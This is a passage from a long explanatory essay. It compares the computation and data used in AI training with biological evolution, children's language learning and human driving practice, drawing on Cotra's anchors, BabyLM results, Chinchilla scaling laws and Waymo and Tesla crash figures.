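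She doubts that training would take this much computation. She gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, puts 80% on possibilities that need less computation, and leaves 10% for the chance that even evolution's total would not be enough. One of her reasons is AlphaStar, a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II using about 10^23 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOPS, evolution performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. The comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' efficiency, because AlphaStar began by imitating records of human games.

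### The world around the brains

Both estimates count only what happens inside animals' heads. But brains evolve in response to things outside them, such as food, weather and other animals, and a rerun of evolution would have to simulate those too. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects the published versions of this objection. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics it covers, says that a rerun would also need simulated bodies to connect the brains to their surroundings, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. She thinks the simulation could take a significant share of the total computation but does not expect it to hold up progress.

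The critics' figures vary very widely. One adds between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more for the environment, which is negligible compared with 10^41. Another estimates 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

Both extremes can look reasonable, depending on how the computing is divided. If the environment got as much computing as Cotra's worms, each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would have about 2 × 10^12 FLOPS, roughly what a modest graphics card delivers and enough to run a detailed video game. The same total divided among the worms is 10,000 FLOPS each, which is very little for simulating soil, water and everything else a worm touches.

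Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours trying to narrow the range, and gave up. They could not tell how much more computation a simulation needs as more creatures interact in it. They also saw a problem with basing the estimate on the simplest world that would do, because this would replace the attractive feature of Cotra's anchor, that it measures something that happened, with a guess about a world that has never existed.

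Ege Erdil estimated how much energy Earth received from the Sun, which powered nearly all of evolution, and calculated that it could support 10^45 FLOP at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation using the efficiency of a human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and that of a whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. They treat these two figures as upper bounds because they assume that nature as a whole turns energy into computation less efficiently than humans do. They describe their work as an unpolished draft.

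| Estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 3 × 10^38 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra, evolution anchor | 10^41 |
| Sunlight, at a human brain's efficiency | 6 × 10^40 |
| Sunlight, at the theoretical limit | 10^45 |
| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10^60 |

Some of the simulations would require more computation than sunlight could have powered. This is possible because simulating a physical process in detail can take far more operations than the process itself performs. The table therefore mixes the computation that evolution used with the computation that people would need to copy it. Only the second matters to an engineer, and it depends on how faithful the copy has to be.

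Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated environment has to be very realistic. Evolution took place in a physical world that nobody had to simulate, but it also had to produce creatures with fast reflexes and excellent eyesight. Someone who wanted abstract reasoning could build a much simpler world that rewards it, and could perhaps test a candidate without simulating its entire life. Nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simple world, so this remains a plausible guess.

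### What engineers could leave out

The totals above include natural selection's waste, which engineers would not have to copy. In the earlier example, the variant with a 1% advantage usually died out, and even when it survived, it spread slowly. An engineer who knew that the variant was better could copy it into the whole population at once.

A mutation that gives a 1% advantage in number of offspring is hard to detect from offspring counts alone, because the luck in each individual's count is about a hundred times larger than the advantage. It would take some 40,000 carriers for the difference to stand out clearly. Cotra therefore expects cleaner tests, which measure the wanted behaviour directly, to save a lot of computation. Unlike natural selection, engineers could also present the tests in order of difficulty, so that simulated creatures do not get stuck, and use what one mutation does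 to predict what similar ones will do.

Cotra also suggests simulating fewer creatures. The number of worms depended on how many the world could feed, and she thinks it was probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

An experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute, described for the institute in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), gives some idea of the limits to this. Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues filled a chessboard-like world with simple software creatures, each controlled by a small neural network. The creatures had to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. Their offspring inherited the network with random mutations. The creatures learned nothing during their lives, and the researchers set no goal and gave no score. Creatures that gathered more food and water left more descendants.

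The team varied the creatures' senses and the size of the world. Some creatures could sense only the square they stood on, while others could see nearby squares or had a kind of compass. One of the larger worlds had 1,024 squares on each side and 10,000 inhabitants. Where food lay far from water, creatures with a compass evolved long journeys from the ocean onto land and back. Better senses also affected whether creatures evolved to attack rivals, which won them everything on a contested square. Useful behaviour emerged reliably in large worlds, but in small ones it sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or the spread of mutations that did harm in the long run.

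Populations can be too small as well as too large, and cutting a search's population to save computing may lose its best discoveries. The behaviour that has evolved in Walsman's simulations is still modest. He asks what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and says nobody knows yet. His simulations run on single high-end graphics processors. At 10^15 FLOPS, one processor would need about 3 × 10^18 years to perform the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimates. Walsman presents the work as a way to find out which conditions allow which behaviours to evolve, not as a way to engineer AI in the near term.

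Shulman and Bostrom write that the total saving in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. There has been only one run of evolution to study, and no one can say what share of its selection acted on intelligence. The separate savings also overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. Above all, the saving depends on how common workable designs for intelligence are and whether small improvements lead to them, and anyone who knew that would already know most of what the estimate is meant to find out. If Earth was also unusually lucky, repeating evolution would take more computation, and one estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt list adds as many as six orders of magnitude for this.

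### What today's models did instead

In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the largest published figure at the time. Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times larger. A training run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would still fall eleven orders of magnitude short of it. The high end of Shulman and Bostrom's range is ten orders of magnitude above Cotra's anchor.

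Grok 4 and its competitors can write programs and hold conversations, which no worm can do, but they learned from text and images that people had made. Evolution had already produced the brains behind this material, and the networks could absorb much of what those brains had worked out. The success of language models therefore does not show that engineers have repeated evolution with fourteen orders of magnitude less computation. Nor does it test route (b), in which intelligence appears from a simulated struggle for survival with no intelligent beings to copy. If anything, it supports route (a), since engineers found a method that evolution never used.

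In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes expects engineers to keep writing learning algorithms themselves, including the one that produces artificial general intelligence (AGI). He rejects the view that an automatic search will do the main design work, as evolution did for the brain, and find an intelligence that then runs without further help from the search. In his analogy, the programmers take the place of evolution, their code corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to a lifetime of learning.

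He argues from history that inventors who copy nature's designs do not copy the process that produced them. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not develop their gliders by variation and selection. The well-known learning algorithms in AI likewise came from people who understood what they were writing, even if an automatic search later tuned a few settings.

He also argues that automatic search suits programs that are quick to run but very complicated. A program that recognises trucks in photographs qualifies because it must handle trucks of every shape and colour, and a computer can try it thousands of times a second. By contrast, a learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of candidates is infeasible, but its principles are simple enough for people to find, such as the idea that things seen once are likely to appear again.

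Cotra notes that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have searched among compact recipes for growing one. But she doubts that engineers could quickly write a comparable recipe. It would have to control millions of operations for each adjustable number it contained, whereas ordinary neural networks perform between 1 and 100. She thinks researchers would first need to understand how genes build a brain, or invent something equally good without that understanding.

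The best reply to Byrnes is that language models learn in context using a procedure no engineer wrote. Gradient descent produced it while improving the models' prediction of text, so an automatic search has already found a learning procedure inside a network, and people are still trying to work out how it operates. Byrnes anticipated this reply when GPT-3 was the leading example. He conceded that such a model is in a sense a learning algorithm, but doubted that it was the right sort for AGI. He argued that people revise their knowledge while thinking and build on the revision, whereas GPT-3's parameters stay fixed as it answers.

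Later models have kept the same basic arrangement and become far more capable, which counts against his forecast. But this doesn't mean that developing AI requires as much computation as evolution did. People designed the network and the training method and wrote the data, and the search that found in-context learning used a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP.

### A proof that learning intelligence is intractable

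Cognitive scientists and computer scientists including Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no amount of engineering skill will make this approach work. They claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time.

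Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the theorem and disputes it. In the theorem, an imaginary engineer can draw as many samples as she likes from a source that pairs situations with human behaviour. She only has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves suitably in new situations slightly more often than random choice would. Her advantage over chance may even shrink as the situations get larger, provided it does not shrink too fast.

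The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a source of examples labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. Computer scientists had already shown that this puzzle is intractable, on standard assumptions.

Suppose the engineer had a fast method that worked for any source of examples. You could apply it to the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold; otherwise, the second would. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so the engineer's method cannot exist.

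Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but they dispute that this makes building such a system practical. Their theorem is about the building, so the existence of brains does not by itself refute it. A program can exist and run quickly even when no fast method would find it.

Guerzhoy's criticism is more damaging. The proof shows that no method works for every source of examples, but a class of problems can be intractable as a whole while many of its members are easy. The engineer needs a method for only one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. The people in her data move chess pieces according to the rules, and they write words, not random strings of letters. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so the same reasoning would show that a network cannot learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though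 networks have done this since 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

People can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, whose output is meant to be unpredictable. Someone might use this fact to try to repair the proof, but Guerzhoy replies that people usually do such things with pen and paper. If the data include their written steps, the learner's task may become much easier. The learner will fail if the data leave out a secret key, but we would learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from that failure.

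Guerzhoy also points out that real learners have priors. Some networks learn images easily because their design suits images. A design that suits human behaviour might also exist, though perhaps no one will ever find it. He does not claim to have shown that the engineer's task is tractable.

His point about priors improves the retort about brains. Children learn to behave like people from a limited amount of experience, so a learner that starts with the right prior must be able to learn human behaviour. The hard part is then finding that prior. Evolution used perhaps 10^41 FLOP to find one, and engineers have to do it with much less computation.

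On these estimates, route (b) needs ingenuity as well as computing power, although it was supposed to need only the latter. To bring Cotra's total down to the scale of Grok 4's training, engineers would have to improve on natural selection by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. As with route (a), evidence that they can must come from outside the evolutionary argument. Cotra points to programs that recognise objects and control movement. Animals were under strong pressure to evolve these abilities, and engineers obtained them with vastly less computation, though the saving may not carry over to other abilities.

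## Learning a language from a child's share of words

Children learn to talk from far less language than a commercial AI model is trained on, which makes them the usual example of a learner with a good prior. Most comparisons use the round figure of 100 million words by the age of 13. BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on small amounts of text, uses this figure as the word limit for its main event. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood.

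Frontier models, the most capable of the day, learn from tens of trillions of tokens, and Patel's range extends into the hundreds of trillions. Companies seldom publish the figure for their best models, but Meta gave up to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, a model from 2025. That is 200,000 times Patel's figure for an adult. A 13-year-old's 100 million words are about 130 million tokens, so the ratio for a child is about 300,000. BabyLM's own comparison, with DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, gives a ratio of well over 10,000. The ratio grew between 2022 and 2025 because companies found more text, not because networks became worse at learning.

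These ratios also compare learners that are learning different things. Unlike a 13-year-old, a frontier model picks up tax law, organic chemistry and more languages than anyone speaks. A fairer measure would be how many words a network needs to learn what a child knows about language, and BabyLM comes closest to testing that.

### What a network learns from 100 million words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers' report on the first round, estimates that large language models learn from 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children do. Entrants try to close this gap by training models on at most 100 million words in the main track, or 10 million in a smaller one. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. The text that the organisers supplied in 2025 included 29 million words of conversation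 with children and 26 million from children's stories, as well as film subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles. Entrants may use other text within the same word limit. Since 2025, a model may go through its text at most ten times, so one in the main track can still process a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared several years of results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score roughly 90%, and adults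 taken as a group score 96%. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. On common constructions, a network trained on about as many words as a child hears comes within a few points of an individual adult.

Progress beyond this has been slow. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that no new entry on the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry averaged 58.4. On the 10-million-word track, a model whose training concentrated on the words it predicted worst scored one point higher than GPT-BERT.

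Models trained on a child's share of words do poorly on tests that need more than grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading models from the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word track as it stood on 8 September 2026, with the paper's own entry at the top. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Another test describes objects moving in and out of boxes and asks what a box contains at the end. The models scored between 17% and 29% on it, and guessing would have given 20% in the 2025 version, which had five possible answers. Ten times as much text does not fix the problem. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the highest score so far on the 100-million-word track for elementary world knowledge is 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Charpentier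 and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at telling when a speaker had broken the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

To turn "The boy who is crying can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can", which belongs to the main clause. A learner who had heard only short questions might conclude that the first "is" or "can" always moves, and say "Is the boy who crying can swim?" Children rarely hear sentences that rule this out, yet they learn the right rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that children are born with constraints specific to language, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Networks that learned from less than 100 million words do barely better than chance at forming such questions. In one of the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed,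 a network did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million.

Researchers disagree about what these results show. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include the competition's organisers, concluded from its first round that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though they do not yet learn the way a child does. Bazin and colleagues think the failures on rarer constructions matter more, because Chomsky's argument rests on those cases. They conclude that the small networks have not refuted him, but that the failures do not prove him right either. Frontier models form these questions without difficulty although nobody built a grammar into them, so enough text can evidently substitute for inborn constraints, but no one has established how much is needed.

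### Simpler text and better lessons

BabyLM's entrants have repeatedly trained networks on text ordered from easy to hard, because children may learn better when adults speak to them in short sentences first and harder ones later. This approach, called curriculum learning, was again the most popular in 2025. Teams have ranked sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but none of these orderings has brought a consistent improvement. Orderings that a program works out from the network's own predictions during training do make a substantial difference, but parents could not use them when speaking to a child.

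The kind of text matters less than one might expect. GPT-2, an older network design, got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of conversation with children as from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. But another study found that a mixture made for children worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and networks learn by different computations, since a good model of a child ought to benefit from a child's input. It is uncertain, however, how much children depend on being spoken to. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults speak little to young children, who still learn the language.

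Text improved by a large language model has helped a good deal. *Qwenfant* (2026), an entry to the multilingual track, used such a model to summarise and translate the training text, which together with other changes raised the score 11 points above its baseline. The large model had learned from far more text than any child meets, and some of what it learned may have passed into the summaries, so the result is weaker evidence about learning from few words. But a child's 100 million words also come from people who already know the language and can choose what to say.

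### What the genome can carry

A common reply to all these comparisons is that they leave out evolution. On this view, evolution did the pre-training, the main phase of a language model's training, and childhood is only a short round of adjustment afterwards.

The genome is too small for that to be literally true. DNA has four letters, so each of the genome's three billion base pairs carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or the 750 megabytes that Cotra used. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a byte per letter, four times what is needed, but his argument still holds with the smaller figure.) A human brain has about 10^14 synapses. Storing a single bit about the strength of each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode how neurons connect and how to build the rest of the body.

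A small genome can specify a large brain if much of the brain follows a pattern, just as a short program can draw elaborate wallpaper. But a small genome cannot hold a vast number of unrelated facts, and a vocabulary consists largely of such facts. Words are also too recent and too local for natural selection to have encoded them in the genome. A baby with French parents who grows up in a Japanese-speaking home learns Japanese from the speech it hears.

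Genes can pass on only so much information, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that the compact rules evolution found for wiring a brain account for much of what animals can do at birth or soon after. Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They had a small network generate the connection strengths of a much larger one, which shrank the description of the large network by several orders of magnitude. On some tasks, the large network then performed nearly as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. So a genome can carry some finished skills in compressed form. But the tasks were far simpler than language, and it is unknown how far a language user's knowledge could be compressed.

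Besides such skills, a genome can carry a design for a learner. It can set the architecture (which regions the brain has and how they connect), the learning rules (how a synapse changes with use) and the reward functions (what the brain treats as success, such as food, company or the relief of pain). Patel thinks evolution contributed this kind of design, and he reports the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's view that the most important part was the loss functions, the measures of error or success that guide learning. A preference for human voices, for instance, would take few genes and could change everything a baby learns from. Bazin and colleagues similarly suggest that children may respond to whether the speaker is their caretaker, which a network reading a transcript cannot do.

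Evolution therefore gave the child something more like the code that trains a model, as in Byrnes's analogy, than like a trained model. If this code accounts for the difference between children and networks, the part that networks lack is at most 750 megabytes long and probably much shorter. Code that short could still be very hard to find.

### Counting what children see and hear

Children also learn from everything they see and touch. A child who hears the word "zebra" already knows what animals and stripes look like, which is most of what they need to learn the word. A network that has only text has to infer the meaning from the words that appear around it.

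Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a well-known estimate of this extra input in 2024. He multiplied two million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. The result is about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, or 57 times the size of a text of 10 trillion tokens stored at two bytes each.

His rate for each fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from the retinas of guinea pigs in 2006, and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through its million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to the information from the first. With these corrections, and a longer childhood, the sum is as follows:

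- retinal output: 1.2 × 10^7 bits a second × 2 × 10^8 waking seconds by age 12 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits
- frontier text: 4 × 10^13 tokens × 4 bits a token = 1.6 × 10^14 bits

The retinal output is 15 times larger than the text. Each token of text adds only about four bits, because a token has about four letters and English is so predictable that each letter adds about one bit.

The calculation removes the predictable part of the text but leaves a lot of repetition in the visual signal, such as the same kitchen a child sees every morning. Nobody knows how much of this repetition to remove. Patel estimates a person's whole sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits a token, the retinal estimate would come to 600 trillion by age 12, more than a thousand times as many. The child receives more data than a frontier model by the retinal estimate, but far less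 by Patel's.

Patel's reply does not depend on the choice of unit. People who are blind from birth miss all of this visual input, yet they learn to speak fluently and their general intelligence is like anyone else's. If human learning depended on the volume of sensory data, losing the largest source of it should severely impair learning. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even fewer words than his 200 million tokens, and that is evidently enough.

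People who are both deaf and blind learn language mainly through touch, but they add only limited support to the argument because they are few, many learn with intensive individual teaching, and the most famous, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Nor has anyone grown up with text alone. A blind child handles objects, hears them fall and learns what its actions do. These cases show that people can learn language without most of the sensory stream, but not whether a learner needs some contact with the things that words refer to. Even a small amount of contact may help a great deal.

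Adding pictures has not yet helped the small networks. BabyLM ran a separate track for text with images, and nobody beat the organisers' own models on it in 2024. Only one team entered in 2025, and it did not beat them either. Charpentier and colleagues think the ready-made image data they supplied may have held the entries back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for what a toddler sees, because a toddler can pick things up and turn them round.

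### Whether a bigger network would need less text

Brains are also larger than current models. Patel guesses that a frontier model has about five trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is twenty times larger. Larger networks generally learn more from the same text.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much more when they designed Chinchilla in 2022. They trained over 400 networks and fitted a formula to the results:

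*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵃ* + *B*/*Dᵇ*

Here *L* is the loss, the network's average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the error that no network could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the error from the network's limited size, and the term with *D* is the error from limited training text. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants estimated by the fit.

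The computing that training takes is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. With a fixed amount of computing, the best split is the one where 1% more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more text would. That happens when

*a* × *A*/*Nᵃ* = *b* × *B*/*Dᵇ*,

so the size term is *b*/*a* times the text term, and the two add up to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*Dᵇ*.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the text term can rise to (1 + *b*/*a*) times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the text term varies as 1/*Dᵇ*, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

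(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*).

With the exponents from 2022, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the factor is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. At that factor, even an infinitely large network would need 4.7 trillion tokens to match one trained on 40 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of about 7. Patel, who rounds the factor to ten, concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

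The factor depends on the starting point. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than the best split would use, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and a model that has to fit inside a car must be smaller still. Extra parameters help such a model more than they help one trained at the best split. The table shows the reduction in text for both starting points, using the exponents from 2022, with the corrected ones in brackets.

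| Starting point | 20 times the parameters | Unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best split of computing | 4.5 (4.1) | 8.5 (7.1) |
| Ten times more text than the best split for that size | 12 (13) | 29 (29) |

All of these figures are small compared with 200,000, but applying them to brains takes several assumptions. Nobody knows whether a synapse is worth one parameter, or ten, or a tenth. The formula comes from networks thousands of times smaller than a brain, and it describes one way of learning, so a better learning rule would have different constants. The formula also predicts only the loss. People are much worse than language models at guessing the next token of a web page, so they have not reached a frontier model's loss on 200 million tokens, but have learned other things from those tokens. A small fall in the loss can also accompany a large rise in some ability, which would make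 size more valuable than the formula suggests. The calculation does rule out the idea that a brain is simply Chinchilla with more parameters.

### The data for one more skill

Evolution, eyesight and a large brain might account for the first few trillion tokens, but Patel points out that they do not explain why a model that has already read those tokens needs so much more data for each further skill. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on examples from specialists. Some turn old documents into polished Word files, and others write realistic legal reviews of company mergers. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of these specialists, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. The models then practise by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores each attempt and training makes the successful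 ones more likely. A model may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may do it once or twice.

The main reply is that trained models can also learn quickly in context. A frontier model given the manual for an unfamiliar programming library can often use the library correctly straight away, and it may need only one example of a new notation to continue in the same style. On this view, the initial training on trillions of words corresponds to childhood and schooling, since both people and models learn slowly until they have knowledge to build on. People also become much slower at a task when experimenters disguise its familiar features.

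A network takes longer to acquire that stock. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the BabyLM models by prompting alone, without training them further on each task, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for in-context learning to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This is 12 to 25 times what Patel thinks a person encounters before adulthood, a real difference but far smaller than 200,000 times.

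In-context learning also doesn't provide the reliability that the specialists' examples are meant to give a model. If a manual and a few examples could make a model as reliable as a professional, companies could save most of those billions. But their spending is a poor measure of the minimum data a skill needs because, as Patel himself says, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so it has little reason to economise. Trained models probably begin a new skill about as quickly as people do, at least when the skill resembles something in their training, but then need far more practice to become reliable at it.

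### How much of the gap each explanation covers

Brain size is the only explanation with a formula for estimating its effect. Llama 4 Scout was a fairly small model trained on a great deal of text, so a factor of 29 suits it better than 8.5. It received 300,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old, and dividing by 29 leaves a factor of about 10,000 that brain size doesn't explain.

Sensory data would close the whole data gap between people and language models if bits from the retina counted the same as bits of text. On Patel's count of tokens, it would lower the ratio for an adult from 200,000 to somewhere between about a hundred and a few thousand. But blind people learn language without most of that data, so on either count it doesn't explain much about how people learn. In tests so far, using simpler text and ordering it carefully have closed almost none of the gap.

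An inherited design for learning could explain the rest of the gap, but no one can measure how much it contributes. Until researchers can identify the learning rule or reward responsible, "evolution" is mostly a name for the unexplained part of the gap. The genes could not hold a finished store of linguistic knowledge, which is what the comparison with pre-training suggests children inherit.

A network trained on 100 million words judges common sentences nearly as well as an adult, so little is left to explain about the most ordinary part of grammar. The network fails with rarer constructions and simple facts about the physical world, while a frontier model trained on several hundred thousand times as much text succeeds with both. The amount of text a network needs to match what a child knows lies somewhere between the two. Until someone finds that amount, the network could need anywhere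 from ten to many thousands of times as many words as a child.

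## Learning to drive a car and to handle objects

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, while the companies that build self-driving cars have recorded far more driving. Waymo (2026), owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). By late November 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 18 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, about 7.2 billion of them in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Tesla's system requires a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over.

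Thirty hours at an average of 30 miles an hour is 900 miles. Waymo's total is 300,000 times that, and Tesla's is 20 million times. Both ratios are misleading, because the totals measure how far the systems have driven, not how much practice they needed or how well they drive.

### How well driverless cars drive

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the streets where researchers have compared them. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates based on police reports and state mileage figures. Human Progress lists the reductions for each type of crash. The researchers work for Waymo, so an outside check is important.

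One comparison came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a July preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Another comparison, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), used insurance claims.

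| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | injury crashes: 96% fewer at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, 93% fewer involving a single vehicle |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
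| Waymo | over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or worse |

These results hold for particular places and conditions. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and drove mostly on slower streets. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a sober and alert driver would be harder to beat. In the insurance comparison, the reductions were nearly the same (86% and 90%) against recent human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, so newer cars do not explain the difference.

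In Austin, where Waymo had driven the fewest miles of the study's four cities, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The study included only about 64 driverless crashes across all four cities, so the Austin figure could easily be due to chance.

Injury figures are also hard to compare because driverless taxis often travel empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators of driverless cars. Of 167 driverless crashes, 87 involved a car with no one in it. Someone was hurt in 28% of the 167, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. They do not affect the IIHS figure of 68%, which covers crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

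Jang also found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

Weather and geography still limit the cars more than they limit people. Earlier in 2026 Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio because of flooding and updated the software to detect floodwater. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service resumed in September. In Las Vegas, Waymo's service area was 24 square miles in October. A newly licensed teenager is allowed to drive across the whole country, but may not drive well.

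Tesla's figures are weaker evidence of how well a machine drives by itself. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports the company's own count for the previous twelve months in North America. With the supervised system on, Teslas had one collision serious enough to set off an airbag or similar device for every 6 million miles. Teslas driven manually, with emergency braking and other active aids, had one for every 2 million miles. Tesla counts a collision against the system if it was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. A collision therefore still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment, but not if the driver takes over ten seconds before impact. People may also switch the system on mostly where driving is easy, which would improve its record.

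Tesla also runs its own taxis. It announced in early December that they had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

### How much practice they needed

Companies let a car drive without a human driver only once they trust its system. Most of Waymo's 270 million driverless miles therefore came after its system had learned to drive, though the company can still learn from them. According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. It passed 20 million at about the time it opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Twenty million miles is a better estimate of the real driving behind the first public service, and it is about 22,000 times a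 teenager's 900 miles. It excludes simulated driving, which Waymo also used heavily.

Tesla's count of 18 billion miles is an even worse measure of what its networks learned from. It covers several years and many versions of the software. According to Amar Ujala, it comes from distance and driving-mode data that cars send when they go into Park. The count measures how much people have used the system, while the networks are trained on video and other recordings that engineers select.

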